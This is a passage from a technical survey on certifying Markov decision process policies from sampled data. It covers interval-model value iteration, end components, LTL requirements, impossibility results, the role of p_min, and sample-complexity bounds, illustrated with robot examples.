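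The same rule is dangerous for an avoid requirement, where the certificate is 1 minus the highest probability of entering the bad set. The iteration approaches that probability from below, so stopping early makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose a robot takes millisecond steps, and in each step it reaches the goal with probability 0.0000006 and the hazard with probability 0.0000001. The first update raises the hazard's probability from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops at changes below one millionth would stop there and report a 0.9999999 probability of avoiding the hazard, when the true probability is 6/7, about 0.857.

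*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that PRISM and the Julia package IntervalMDP.jl use unsound stopping rules for interval models. The sound alternative is to compute a second sequence that starts at 1 and approaches the value from above, and stop when the two sequences are close. For the robot's worst case, the upper sequence begins 0.851, 0.806, 0.793. After ten updates, the two sequences differ by 0.000006. This gap measures only the numerical error in the worst-case value of 0.787. The distance between 0.787 and 0.927 comes from the data, and more updates do not reduce it.

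Upper bounds can get stuck, however. Suppose the robot can wait by driving back and forth between two bays, p and q, and can leave q for s0, whose worst-case value is 0.787. The best worst-case value in both bays is also 0.787, because the robot gains nothing by waiting. But if both upper bounds start at 1, driving from either bay to the other appears to be worth 1, so neither bound ever falls. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) illustrates the same effect in an ordinary MDP.

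The two bays form an end component, a set of states and actions in which the policy can keep the system forever. To fix the problem, the program collapses the end component by merging p and q into one state and deleting the moves between them. Only the exit to s0 remains, and the upper bound falls to 0.787. Meggendorfer and colleagues credit this idea to Brázdil and others (2014) and to Haddad and Monmege (2018). They extended it to a wide range of uncertainty sets, provided that all distributions in Δ(s, a) have the same support. Nature then cannot add or remove transitions, so the policy alone determines whether the run stays in the end component. Under this condition, the problem does not arise for a fixed policy if the program first assigns 0 to the states that cannot reach the target.

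If nature can set a transition's probability to zero, it may be able to trap the robot in one of the bays. The bays can then have different values, so merging them would be wrong. Algorithms for stochastic games handle such cases by lowering, or "deflating", the upper bounds of certain end components, as do Ashok and colleagues. Meggendorfer and colleagues have an efficient method for maximising total reward in this setting, but for some other objectives it may need to go through exponentially many supports.

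Sound stopping adds little running time in practice. In the reported experiments, which used a precision of 10⁻⁶, checking a model with 217,155 states took 88 seconds, compared with 40 for PRISM. Checking one with 46,878 states took 78 seconds, compared with 111 for PRISM.

### Requirements that need memory

Whether a run meets an LTL formula can depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. The automaton for the formula records what matters about those events. The model checker builds a product whose states are pairs (x, q) of a model state x and an automaton state q. When the model moves from x to x′, the automaton reads the labels of x and moves from q to q′. The transition from (x, q) to (x′, q′) has the same probability interval as the transition from x to x′. A run meets the formula exactly when it satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition, for example visiting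 certain automaton states infinitely often.

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012) used this construction in *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* to find policies with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They assumed a constant support and approximated the probabilities by value iteration.

Nature has more freedom in the product than in the original model. In the definition Jiang and colleagues use, nature picks a distribution for each product state and action. A model state appears in the product once for every automaton state that can accompany it, and nature may choose differently in each copy. Suppose a robot leaves a junction to the west with probability w and otherwise to the east, then returns, where w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement is that the first trip goes west and the second goes east. In any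 real environment w is the same for both trips, so the satisfaction probability is w(1 − w), which is at least 0.24. In the product, nature can choose w = 0.4 for the first trip and w = 0.6 for the second, which lowers the probability to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The certificate of 0.16 is still sound, but it is a third lower than the worst real case. More data shrinks the difference. With w between 0.49 and 0.51, the certificate is 0.2401 and the worst real case is 0.2499.

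### Stable and unstable models

Certificates for long-run requirements are very sensitive to whether a lower bound is zero. Suppose a patrolling robot must visit its charging station infinitely often. From the corridor, each step takes it to the station with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. From the station, it always goes back to the corridor. Whichever probabilities nature picks from the interval, the robot visits the station infinitely often with probability 1, so the certificate is 1. If the interval instead runs from 0 to 0.2, nature can pick 0 at every step and keep the robot in the corridor forever, so the certificate is 0.

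Bahmani and colleagues build their theory on this distinction. They call an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero. All models within the intervals then have the same graph. Their results cover the ω-regular requirements, the conditions on infinite runs that finite automata can express. These include all LTL formulas.

For a stable model, verification has two stages. The first ignores the exact probabilities and treats the product as an ordinary MDP. The program finds the accepting end components, where the policy can stay forever and meet the acceptance condition with probability 1. Nature cannot prevent this because it cannot remove any transition. The program then merges these components into a single target. The second stage, robust reachability, uses the inner step described above to compute the worst-case probability of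 reaching that target.

In an unstable model this reduction can give the wrong answer. The counterexample of Bahmani and colleagues has a state v₂ with two actions, a and b. Action b leads to a state where the policy is certain to win with probability 1/3, and to a losing state with probability 2/3. If the policy picks a, nature can send the run back to v₂ any number of times. But a run that returns forever satisfies the requirement, so nature must eventually let the run leave to have any chance of making the policy lose, and the policy then wins with probability 2/3. Always picking a therefore guarantees a win with probability 2/3. A program that maximises the probability of reaching a state where the win is certain would instead choose b and report 1/3, because under a nature can keep the run from ever reaching such a state.

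For general interval MDPs, Bahmani and colleagues instead construct a stochastic parity game. The policy picks an action, nature picks a distribution from Δ(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Each automaton state has a number, and the policy wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Nature needs only the corners of Δ(s, a), the distributions that are not mixtures of others in the set, but there can be exponentially many. With 21 next states whose intervals all run from 1/42 to 3/42, there are almost 3.9 million corners.

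The choice of automaton also depends on stability. A deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one, which may have several possible moves for the same input. In the product, the policy must choose among these moves without knowing the future. Good-for-MDPs automata allow this without lowering the satisfaction probability in any finite MDP, and Bahmani and colleagues show that they also suffice for stable interval MDPs. Unstable models require good-for-games automata, where the choices must succeed against an opponent.

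| | Stable interval MDPs | General interval MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Ordinary MDP analysis, then robust reachability | Stochastic parity game |
| Suitable automata | Good-for-MDPs | Good-for-games, including deterministic |
| Time to find the states with value 0 or 1, given a nondeterministic Büchi automaton | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the automaton | Exponential in both |

A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits certain states infinitely often. For general interval MDPs, finding the states with value 0 or 1 is EXPTIME-complete if the requirement is a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and 2EXPTIME-complete if it is an LTL formula. The matching lower bounds hold even for ordinary MDPs, so the difficulty comes from the requirement, not the intervals. For stable models with a good-for-MDPs automaton, the time is polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton.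 This matters in practice because models often have millions of transitions, while the formulas are short. Computing the other values in a general interval MDP against a Büchi automaton is in UEXPTIME ∩ coUEXPTIME, a subclass of the problems nondeterministic machines can decide in exponential time.

Other papers also cover models where nature can change the graph. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) had already used stochastic games to bound the probability of ω-regular requirements. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide whether a policy can guarantee a requirement with probability 1. It makes no assumption about the model's structure and tests the algorithms on models with up to thousands of states. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular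 Robust MDPs* (2026) uses this probability-1 check as a subroutine for computing exact values.

Bahmani and colleagues tested their method for stable models on two benchmarks. The drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and 0.52 to 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models had 3,200 to 7,200 states and 1 to 6 million transitions. They checked that every model was stable. Simple reachability was fast to check, and formulas that combined staying in the target permanently with avoiding deadlock were among the slowest. They also checked requirements with assumptions, such as "if the system is free of deadlock infinitely often, it reaches its target and its initial region infinitely often".

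They compared two algorithms. The first, strategy improvement, fixes nature's choices, finds the best policy for the resulting ordinary MDP with a linear program, updates nature's choices with the inner step, and repeats. It converged after about five rounds on a model with 1,600 states, and it is exact apart from rounding errors. The second is value iteration, with a different way of handling stuck upper bounds. Every update multiplies them by a factor slightly below 1, and the program stops when they no longer exceed the lower bounds. The lower bound it returns is valid, and a factor close enough to 1 brings it as close to the true value as desired. But the shrunken upper values are no longer upper bounds on the true value, so meeting the stopping condition does not by itself show how precise the result is. Collapsing end components would avoid this problem, since stable models satisfy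 the constant-support condition.

### Are learned models stable?

Bahmani and colleagues write that interval MDPs from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. But a positive observed frequency does not guarantee a positive lower bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound is zero unless the transition's count exceeds

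√(n · ln(2N/δ) / 2).

With 1,000 samples and the error budget of the running example, the Hoeffding lower bound is 0 for any transition observed fewer than 48.9 times. If the patrolling robot moved from the corridor to the station in 48 of 1,000 trials, the Hoeffding interval therefore starts at 0, and the certificate for visiting the station infinitely often is 0. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same count starts at about 0.033, which gives a certificate of 1. A single observation would give a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 0.0000084, which is still enough for a certificate of 1.

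A certifier who prefers Hoeffding's inequality can fix part of this problem. Observing a transition once proves, with no statistical error, that it is possible. Since the true probabilities are fixed, the graph analysis may then treat the transition as present even if its lower bound is zero.

Unseen transitions are a harder problem, because every method gives them a lower bound of zero. Including them preserves the guarantee but makes the learned model unstable. Leaving them out makes the model stable, but the true environment may lie outside it, so the guarantee no longer holds. This choice does not arise if the certifier knows in advance which transitions are possible. In the benchmarks of Bahmani and colleagues, known linear dynamics determine the possible transitions before any sampling. They note in an appendix that for unknown nonlinear dynamics, the intervals may include zero.

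If a requirement has no time limit, even a small upper bound on the probability of a hazard can reduce the certificate to 0. Suppose the patrolling robot never met a hazard in 1,000 trials in the corridor, but nothing rules one out. With the running example's budget, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for the hazard is 0.0048. Nature can send the robot into the hazard with that probability on every step in the corridor. A robot that patrols forever then eventually meets the hazard with probability 1, so the certificate is 0. More trials without a hazard lower the upper bound, but the certificate stays at 0.

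## What must be known about transitions that were never observed?

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and sees only tails. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if heads has any positive chance, however small, and 0 if heads is impossible. The data fit both cases, since even with a one-in-a-million chance of heads, 99.9 percent of such experiments would show only tails. Seeing only tails in more tosses wouldn't settle the question, because a small enough chance of heads would almost certainly give the same result. A single heads would show that heads is possible and that the probability is therefore 1.

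The patrolling robot that never met a hazard in 1,000 trials is in the same position. No better interval can remove this ambiguity, but a step limit removes most of it. After 1,000 tails, a 95 percent upper bound on the chance of heads is 0.003, so the probability of heads within the next ten tosses lies between 0 and 0.03. Discounting has a similar effect. If heads has chance h and the first heads earns a reward of 1, reduced by a factor γ for every toss of delay, the expected reward is h/(1 − γ(1 − h)). For γ = 0.9, this also lies between 0 and 0.03. Both quantities change gradually near h = 0, while the probability of ever tossing heads jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as h is positive.

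### The impossibility results

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) count an LTL formula as learnable if some algorithm can find, in every MDP and with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that a formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies it. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the hazard" are not finitary, so no algorithm can learn them in this sense.

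The proof uses two MDPs that differ in one detail. In a state g the agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The two MDPs swap the roles of the actions. Always taking the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, but until some sample leaves g, the data look the same in both MDPs. An algorithm can then do no better than guess, and in at least one of the MDPs it fails at least half the time. Since N samples all miss the exits with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, keeping the failure probability below δ requires

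N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 22 samples if p = 0.1 and 2,302 if p = 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. It holds even for an algorithm that can choose the state where each sample starts. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to every formula that is not finitary by relabelling the states of larger versions of the two MDPs.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved the same impossibility for avoid requirements. They also give an MDP whose probabilities can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that the best policy for the changed model has value 0 in the original, where another policy has value 1. With discounted rewards, by contrast, the best policy for a close enough model is nearly optimal in the true one.

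Translating the requirement into discounted rewards does not solve the problem. In the translations that Alur and colleagues review, the best policy stays the same only if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown probabilities. If a coin has a 0.001 chance of landing heads on each toss, it eventually lands heads with probability 1, but the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 0.09.

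These theorems concern the search for a nearly optimal policy. A certifier can still report a correct lower bound, but no number of samples fixed in advance can ensure that the bound is close to the true value in every environment. Yang and colleagues list several ways to avoid this problem: use a finitary requirement, accept an interval that may be as wide as [0, 1], change the meaning of the temporal operators, or assume something about the environment.

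### Proving that a given policy reaches its target

The difficulty remains even when the policy is already fixed, as Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. To prove that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1, they look for a ranking supermartingale, a function that gives every state a non-negative value. Outside the target, the expected value after one step must be lower than the current value by at least some fixed positive amount. Because the values cannot fall below 0, a run has probability 0 of avoiding the target forever. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

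According to their theorem, no algorithm can learn or check such a function from a number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP. In their example, the only way from one state to the target is a transition with a tiny probability e. Until that transition appears in the data, e may be 0. This rules out a reliable check, because a proposed function may be valid if e > 0 but is invalid if e = 0.

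The argument has a gap when applied to learning. The example has three states in a row, and the values 2, 1 and 0 are valid for every e > 0, so an algorithm could output them without taking any samples. A slightly larger example closes the gap. Suppose that in two states, x and y, the process almost always stays where it is, and that the only route to the target runs either from x through y or from y through x. The state farther from the target must have the higher value, and no algorithm can determine which state that is before a rare transition occurs.

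The remedy is to assume p_min, a known positive lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. A suitable function is then the expected hitting time V(s), the average number of steps from s to the target. It falls by exactly 1 per step on average, because

V(s) = 1 + the expected value of V at the next state.

Let D be the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the target by its shortest route. Each step on such a route has probability at least p_min, so from any state the run reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_minᴰ. If it does not, the same bound applies to the next D steps, and so on. The expected hitting time is therefore at most D/p_minᴰ.

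The certifier has to compute V on an estimated model. Let B be the largest value of V on that model, and let η be the sum of the absolute errors in all the transition probabilities. The errors change the expected next value by at most Bη, so V remains valid in the true MDP if Bη < 1. Akshay and colleagues show that η < (p_min/2)ᴰ/D is sufficient. For p_min = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.00004 if D = 3 and 10⁻¹⁴ if D = 10. Their bound on the number of samples is thus exponential in D. The certifier doesn't know D either, and the only safe substitute is the number of states minus one.

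In their experiments on seven small models, the condition Bη < 1 failed on three, including one with 100 states in which B was 10,667, but the function was valid on all seven. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

### The test for an overlooked exit

With p_min, a certifier can also test whether a run that seems to be stuck in some set of states really is. If a state-action pair has an exit from the set, each sample takes it with probability at least p_min. The chance that n samples all miss it is therefore at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If the certifier spends a share δ′ of the confidence budget on the test, n must satisfy

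n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − p_min),

which is roughly ln(1/δ′)/p_min.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) uses this bound in a method for Markov chains. In its example, half of all runs reach the target and the others end up moving between two states, t and u. An undiscovered transition from u to the target would raise the probability of reaching the target from 0.5 to 1. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each of t and u are enough to rule out such a transition with 99 percent confidence. An earlier method needed a number of runs that grew exponentially with the number of states.

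The formula assumes that the certifier fixes the set before taking the n samples. Daca and colleagues ensure this by counting only the visits that follow the set's first appearance as a candidate. If the certifier instead reuses the samples that suggested the set, the set automatically contains every next state seen so far, and the relevant error is missing at least one possible next state. A state-action pair has at most 1/p_min possible next states, so by the union bound this error has probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ/p_min. The table gives the samples needed per state-action pair for δ′ = 0.01.

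| p_min | Set fixed in advance | Set chosen from the same samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

With p_min = 0.01, the patrolling robot's 1,000 trials without a hazard exceed the 917 required, so the certifier can delete the hazard from the corridor's possible next states. If the charging station passes the same test, the certified probability of patrolling forever rises from 0 to 1.

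Counting transitions can also prove, with fewer samples, that a policy reaches its target with probability 1, provided the certifier knows all the states and can sample each of them. The policy does so from every state exactly when every state has some path to the target. An observed transition certainly exists, so observed paths prove the claim without statistical error, and p_min is needed only to predict how many samples will reveal them. With 100 states and p_min = 0.1, 73 samples per state reveal a path from every state to the target with probability at least 95 percent.

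The observed paths even give a ranking supermartingale. For some r between 0 and p_min, let a state d steps from the target have the value r + r² + … + rᵈ. A step towards the target lowers the value by rᵈ, while a step in the wrong direction raises it by less than rᵈ · r/(1 − r). The step towards the target has probability at least p_min, which is greater than r, so the value falls on average. With this kind of access, the exponential dependence on D is therefore avoidable. It comes from the accuracy that the expected hitting times require.

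### From delayed Q-learning to a usable algorithm

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave an early algorithm with PAC guarantees for reach requirements without a step limit. Besides p_min, the algorithm needs upper bounds on the number of states and the number of actions per state. It is based on delayed Q-learning and stores an upper and a lower bound on the value of each state-action pair, but no transition probabilities. Each time it samples a pair, it records the current bounds of the next state. After m samples of a pair, it may replace the pair's bounds with the averages of the recorded bounds, with a small safety margin ε̄.

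The delay m grows as 1/ε̄², and ε̄ must be extremely small. For a consensus protocol with 272 states, Ashok and colleagues put m at about 10³³⁸, while the universe is only about 10²⁶ nanoseconds old. Detecting end components also takes impractically many steps. With ten states, two actions in each and p_min = 0.1, the 2014 formula requires single runs of more than 10⁹⁰ steps before it gives any confidence that the run is stuck.

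A revised version, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), presents the algorithm mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible. It also corrects an error in the original analysis, which had applied a bound for independent variables to dependent ones.

The 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues instead counts transitions and builds a partial model. Its update rule uses only the lower confidence bounds on the transition probabilities. These add up to less than 1, and the rule assigns the remaining probability to an outcome of value 0 when it computes the lower value and to one of value 1 when it computes the upper value. With the earlier Hoeffding bounds for the robot (0.551 for the goal, 0.051 for the hazard and 0.251 for the return), the remaining probability is 0.147. The values of s0 then satisfy

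L = 0.551 + 0.251L,

U = 0.551 + 0.251U + 0.147,

which gives L = 0.736 and U = 0.932. The interval MDP gave 0.787 and 0.927, because its upper bounds limit how much of the remaining probability can go to the hazard or the goal.

The rule gives useful results after very few samples. Ashok and colleagues illustrate this with an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. Delayed Q-learning would need more than a billion steps before its first update, whereas the new rule lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.68 after five samples, four of which ended in the dead end.

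Before lowering the upper bounds inside an end component, the algorithm must establish that the data have not missed an exit, so it applies the test above to every state-action pair that appears to stay inside. The published proof reserves no part of δ for this test. It relies on the claim that whenever the test goes wrong, some confidence interval is wrong too. This holds only if p_min exceeds the interval's half-width multiplied by the number of next states. For p_min = 0.1, the half-width after the required number of samples is 0.23, so the argument fails. Reserving part of δ for the test restores the guarantee and changes little else, since δ′ enters the calculations only through its logarithm.

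### What knowing the support is worth

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm in both settings. In the black-box setting, it is given p_min but not the support. In the grey-box setting, it is also given the number of next states for each state-action pair, so it has the whole support once all of them have appeared. It then needs no exit test, and it can assign the remaining probability to the worst or best possible next state instead of to a value of 0 or 1.

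The table shows the width of the interval for the optimal value after at most thirty minutes on five of the sixteen benchmarks.

| Model | States | Grey-box width | Black-box width | Black-box interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 0.548 to 0.556 | 0.551 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 | 0.069 to 0.240 | 0.108 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.285 | 0.379 to 0.664 | 0.5 |
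| wlan-0 | 2,954 | below 0.00001 | 0.867 | 0.133 to 1 | 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the grey-box setting, the interval's width fell below 0.1 within six minutes on fourteen of the sixteen benchmarks and was below 0.01 on fifteen after thirty minutes. Eight results were exact, all with a true value of 1. A program can establish such a value from the graph alone, which explains much of the difference on models like wlan-0. On consensus, where the value depends on the probabilities, the grey-box interval was still eighteen times narrower.

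The size of the model does not explain these differences. The black-box algorithm did better on rabin-3, with 27,766 states, than on consensus, with 272. Ashok and colleagues identify rarely visited parts of end components as the next bottleneck, because the exit test needs enough samples from every pair. Their correctness proof holds for the grey-box intervals, which do not need this test, but it has the gap described above for the black-box intervals. They did not prove that the fast variant used here eventually reaches any desired width.

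### Where p_min and the support can come from

The bound p_min has to come from knowledge of how the system works, because the data cannot supply it. The smallest frequency observed so far sets no limit on the probability of a transition that has never occurred, and using it as p_min would bring back the problem of the coin.

Daca and colleagues mention two sources for a bound. In chemical reaction networks, scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. For a model written in the PRISM language, a program can read a bound from the text without constructing the state space. The second source applies when the model is too large to analyse in full.

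A simulator's code can also supply a bound, but it may be too small to be useful. If each transition depends on one 32-bit random number, every non-zero probability is at least 2⁻³², and the exit test with δ′ = 0.01 needs about 20 billion samples per pair. Physical systems present a similar problem when rare faults matter, since allowing for a fault with probability one in a million per step requires 4.6 million samples.

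Engineers can often justify the support more easily than p_min. A robot on a grid may be able to reach only neighbouring cells in one step, whatever the probabilities, and a protocol's specification lists the messages that can follow each state. The support can safely include next states that never occur, although they may weaken the certificate. If it omits one that can occur, the certificate may be invalid, but a single sample of that transition would reveal the error.

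### What a wrong p_min does to the certificate

Setting p_min too high can invalidate the guarantee, while setting it too low only increases the number of samples needed. Suppose the patrolling robot's engineer assumes p_min = 0.01, but in the corridor the robot runs into a hazard with probability 0.001 per step. With δ′ = 0.01, the test for this one hazard requires 459 trials. The chance that none of them shows the hazard is 0.999⁴⁵⁹, or 63 percent, when it should be at most 1 percent. Whenever this happens, the engineer concludes that the hazard is impossible and certifies that the robot will patrol forever with probability 1, although the true probability is 0.

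If the overlooked transition has probability p, the test misses it with probability about δ′ raised to the power p/p_min. A 1 percent risk therefore becomes 63 percent if p is a tenth of the assumed p_min, and 95 percent if it is a hundredth. Samples can sometimes expose the error, but only through a transition that has been observed, for instance when the upper confidence bound on its probability lies below the assumed p_min.

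Not every certificate depends on this assumption. The robot's lower bound of 0.736 for reaching its goal needs no exit test, because the update rule counts all unexplained probability as failure. In the black-box setting, Ashok and colleagues still use p_min to divide the confidence budget, allowing for up to 1/p_min next states per state-action pair. A certifier who knows the number of states can use that number instead of 1/p_min.

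For an avoid requirement, a step limit serves the same purpose. After 1,000 corridor trials without a hazard, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its probability was 0.0048. Even if the hazard is that likely, the robot survives 100 steps in the corridor with probability 0.62. With 10,000 trials and no hazard, the certified survival probability rises to 0.95.

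## How many samples are needed as the state space grows and the intervals narrow?

Suppose the certifier can sample any state-action pair and wants every interval to have half-width c. An MDP with |S| states, |A| actions in each state and k possible next states for each pair has |S||A|k transitions, which share the confidence budget δ. Setting Hoeffding's half-width equal to c and solving for n gives

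n = ln(2|S||A|k/δ) / (2c²)

samples per pair, and |S||A| · n samples in all. The table uses δ = 0.05, four actions and three next states.

| States | Pairs | Samples per pair, c = 0.01 | Total, c = 0.1 | Total, c = 0.01 | Total, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 53,900 | 216,000 | 21.6 million | 2.2 billion |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 65,400 | 2.6 million | 262 million | 26 billion |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 76,900 | 31 million | 3.1 billion | 308 billion |
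| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 99,900 | 4 billion | 400 billion | 40 trillion |

The size of the model matters mainly because the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of states. Under the union bound, the number of samples per pair grows only logarithmically, so at c = 0.01 each tenfold increase in states requires another 11,500 samples per pair. Going from 100 to 10,000 states raises the number per pair by 43 percent and the total 143-fold. The number of samples also grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, and cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 adds 64 percent to the total for 100 states. Narrowing the intervals has a much larger effect, since dividing c by ten requires a hundred times as many samples.

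A simulator that produces a million transitions per second can generate the 3.1 billion samples needed for 10,000 states in 51 minutes, but a physical robot that takes one step per second would need 97 years. Clopper-Pearson intervals would lower the counts by roughly a fifth. If the certifier has already chosen one deterministic policy, only one action in each state needs to be sampled, and the total for 100 states at c = 0.01 falls from 21.6 million to 4.7 million.

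### From interval width to error in the result

Designers care about the satisfaction probability, and c by itself says little about how precise that will be. Take a policy and a reach requirement, and compare the true model, with values V, to some other model within the intervals, with values V′. In state s, let p and p′ be the two models' distributions over next states under the policy. Then V(s) = Σ p(s′)V(s′) and V′(s) = Σ p′(s′)V′(s′), and subtracting gives

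V′(s) − V(s) = Σ p′(s′) · (V′(s′) − V(s′)) + Σ (p′(s′) − p(s′)) · V(s′).

The second sum is the one-step error e(s). It is the change in value if the run makes one move with the wrong probabilities and then continues in the true model. The first sum is the same difference in values, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again adds e(s) once for every visit to s, so

V′(s0) − V(s0) = Σₛ (expected visits to s in the other model) · e(s).

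This holds whenever the expected numbers of visits are finite. States whose value is fixed at 0 or 1 contribute nothing. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, start from a discounted version, in which a visit after t steps has weight γᵗ.

In the running example with 1,000 samples, the worst-case model sends the robot to the goal with probability 0.551, to the hazard with 0.149 and back to s0 with 0.300. The true probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the one-step error is

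(0.551 − 0.6) · 1 + (0.149 − 0.1) · 0 + (0.300 − 0.3) · 0.857 = −0.049.

The robot visits s0 on average 1/0.7 times, or 1.43, and the value falls by 0.049/0.7 = 0.07, from 0.857 to 0.787.

Now let the robot return to s0 much more often, with probability 0.98, and reach the goal with probability 0.018 and the hazard with 0.002. The true value is 0.9. The robot visits s0 fifty times on average, so every error in the probabilities counts fifty times. To keep the value within 0.07, the intervals need a half-width of 0.07/50 = 0.0014. That takes

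n = ln(120) / (2 · 0.0014²),

or about 1.2 million samples, where 1,000 were enough before. The number of visits rose by a factor of 35, and the number of samples by its square. With 1,000 samples the Hoeffding intervals for the goal and the hazard both start at zero, and all the certifier learns is that the satisfaction probability lies between 0 and 1.

Much of this cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the counts match the true probabilities, Clopper-Pearson intervals certify 0.83 from about 13,000 samples.

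### Why equal widths are a poor target

The visit formula implies that the precision of an interval matters in proportion to how often the run uses that interval and how much the values of the next states differ. If all next states have the same value, the one-step error is zero no matter how wrong the probabilities are.

Suppose a policy uses 100 state-action pairs with three next states each. It visits one pair fifty times per run on average and each of the others in one run out of a hundred. Assume that an error of c in any pair can change the value by c per visit. Keeping the total error below 0.07 with δ = 0.05 and equal interval widths requires a half-width of 0.0014 everywhere and 249 million samples in total. The allocation that needs the fewest samples gives each pair a number proportional to its average visits per run raised to the power 2/3. The total is then 5.7 million, with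 4.3 million for the most visited pair and 14,700 for each of the others.

The certifier usually doesn't know the visit counts before sampling, and they depend on the policy. Equal interval widths are the natural choice for someone who wants to decide on a policy and a requirement later. For a single policy and requirement, they can waste nearly all the data, and in this example they require 43 times as many samples as necessary. Sampling schemes that adapt to the results, or that use what the certifier knows about the model's structure, can avoid much of this waste.

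### Replacing the visits with a time horizon

A sample bound that holds for every policy on every MDP of a given size can't depend on visit counts, so theorists use a time horizon instead. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) consider an estimated MDP with the same possible transitions as the true one and every transition probability within ε/(|S|T) of its true value. They prove that, for every policy, the two models differ by at most ε in the probability of reaching, within T steps, a set of states where the policy can satisfy the requirement forever.

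The proof replaces the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time. Let Mᵢ be the process that uses the estimated probabilities for its first i steps and the true ones afterwards, so M₀ is the true process and M_T uses only estimates. Mᵢ and Mᵢ₊₁ differ only at step i + 1, where there are up to |S| next states, each with a probability error of at most ε/(|S|T) and a value of at most 1. Going from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ therefore changes the expected value by at most ε/T, and the T changes add up to at most ε.

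This is the visit formula with its two factors set to their largest possible values, which are T for the total number of visits and |S| times the error in a single probability for the one-step error. Using these maximums greatly increases the sample count. With 100 states, four actions, three next states per pair, T = 50, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires a half-width of 0.00001 and about 54 billion samples per pair. A certifier who knows that there are only three next states can replace |S| with 3, which lowers the count to 48 million. Because three errors that sum to zero can change the value by no more than the largest of them, a half-width of 0.001 is enough, which requires only 5.4 million samples.

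The size of the automaton, which may be exponential in the length of the LTL formula, does not appear in the bound. The product copies its probabilities from the original MDP, so each sample can be used for every copy of a state. The formula can still affect the number of samples through T, which Fu and Topcu set to the number of steps after which the optimal policy's probability of success is within ε of its final value from every state. A policy computed from the estimated model then comes within 3ε of the optimum, with up to 2ε due to errors in the estimates and up to ε due to cutting runs off after T steps.

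The experiment used an MDP with eight states, T = 15 and a confidence level of 95 percent. Learning ended after 55,321 steps for a permitted error of 0.05, after 136,403 steps for 0.02 and after 274,968 steps for 0.01. These counts are proportional to 1/ε, but the formula for n predicts 1/ε². They differ because the stopping test multiplies a critical value of the normal distribution by the variance of the estimate, whereas the half-width of a confidence interval is the critical value times the standard deviation. For a transition with probability 1/2 and a permitted error of 0.01, the test is satisfied at a half-width of about 0.007, but the theorem requires 0.00003. Two of the three resulting policies were nevertheless optimal, and the third fell short by at most 0.00445. The accuracy required by the theorem was therefore unnecessary in this case, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply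 to these step counts.

### The cost of reaching a state

All these counts assume that the certifier can place the system in any state. If every run has to start in the initial state, the counts must also include the steps needed to reach each sampled state.

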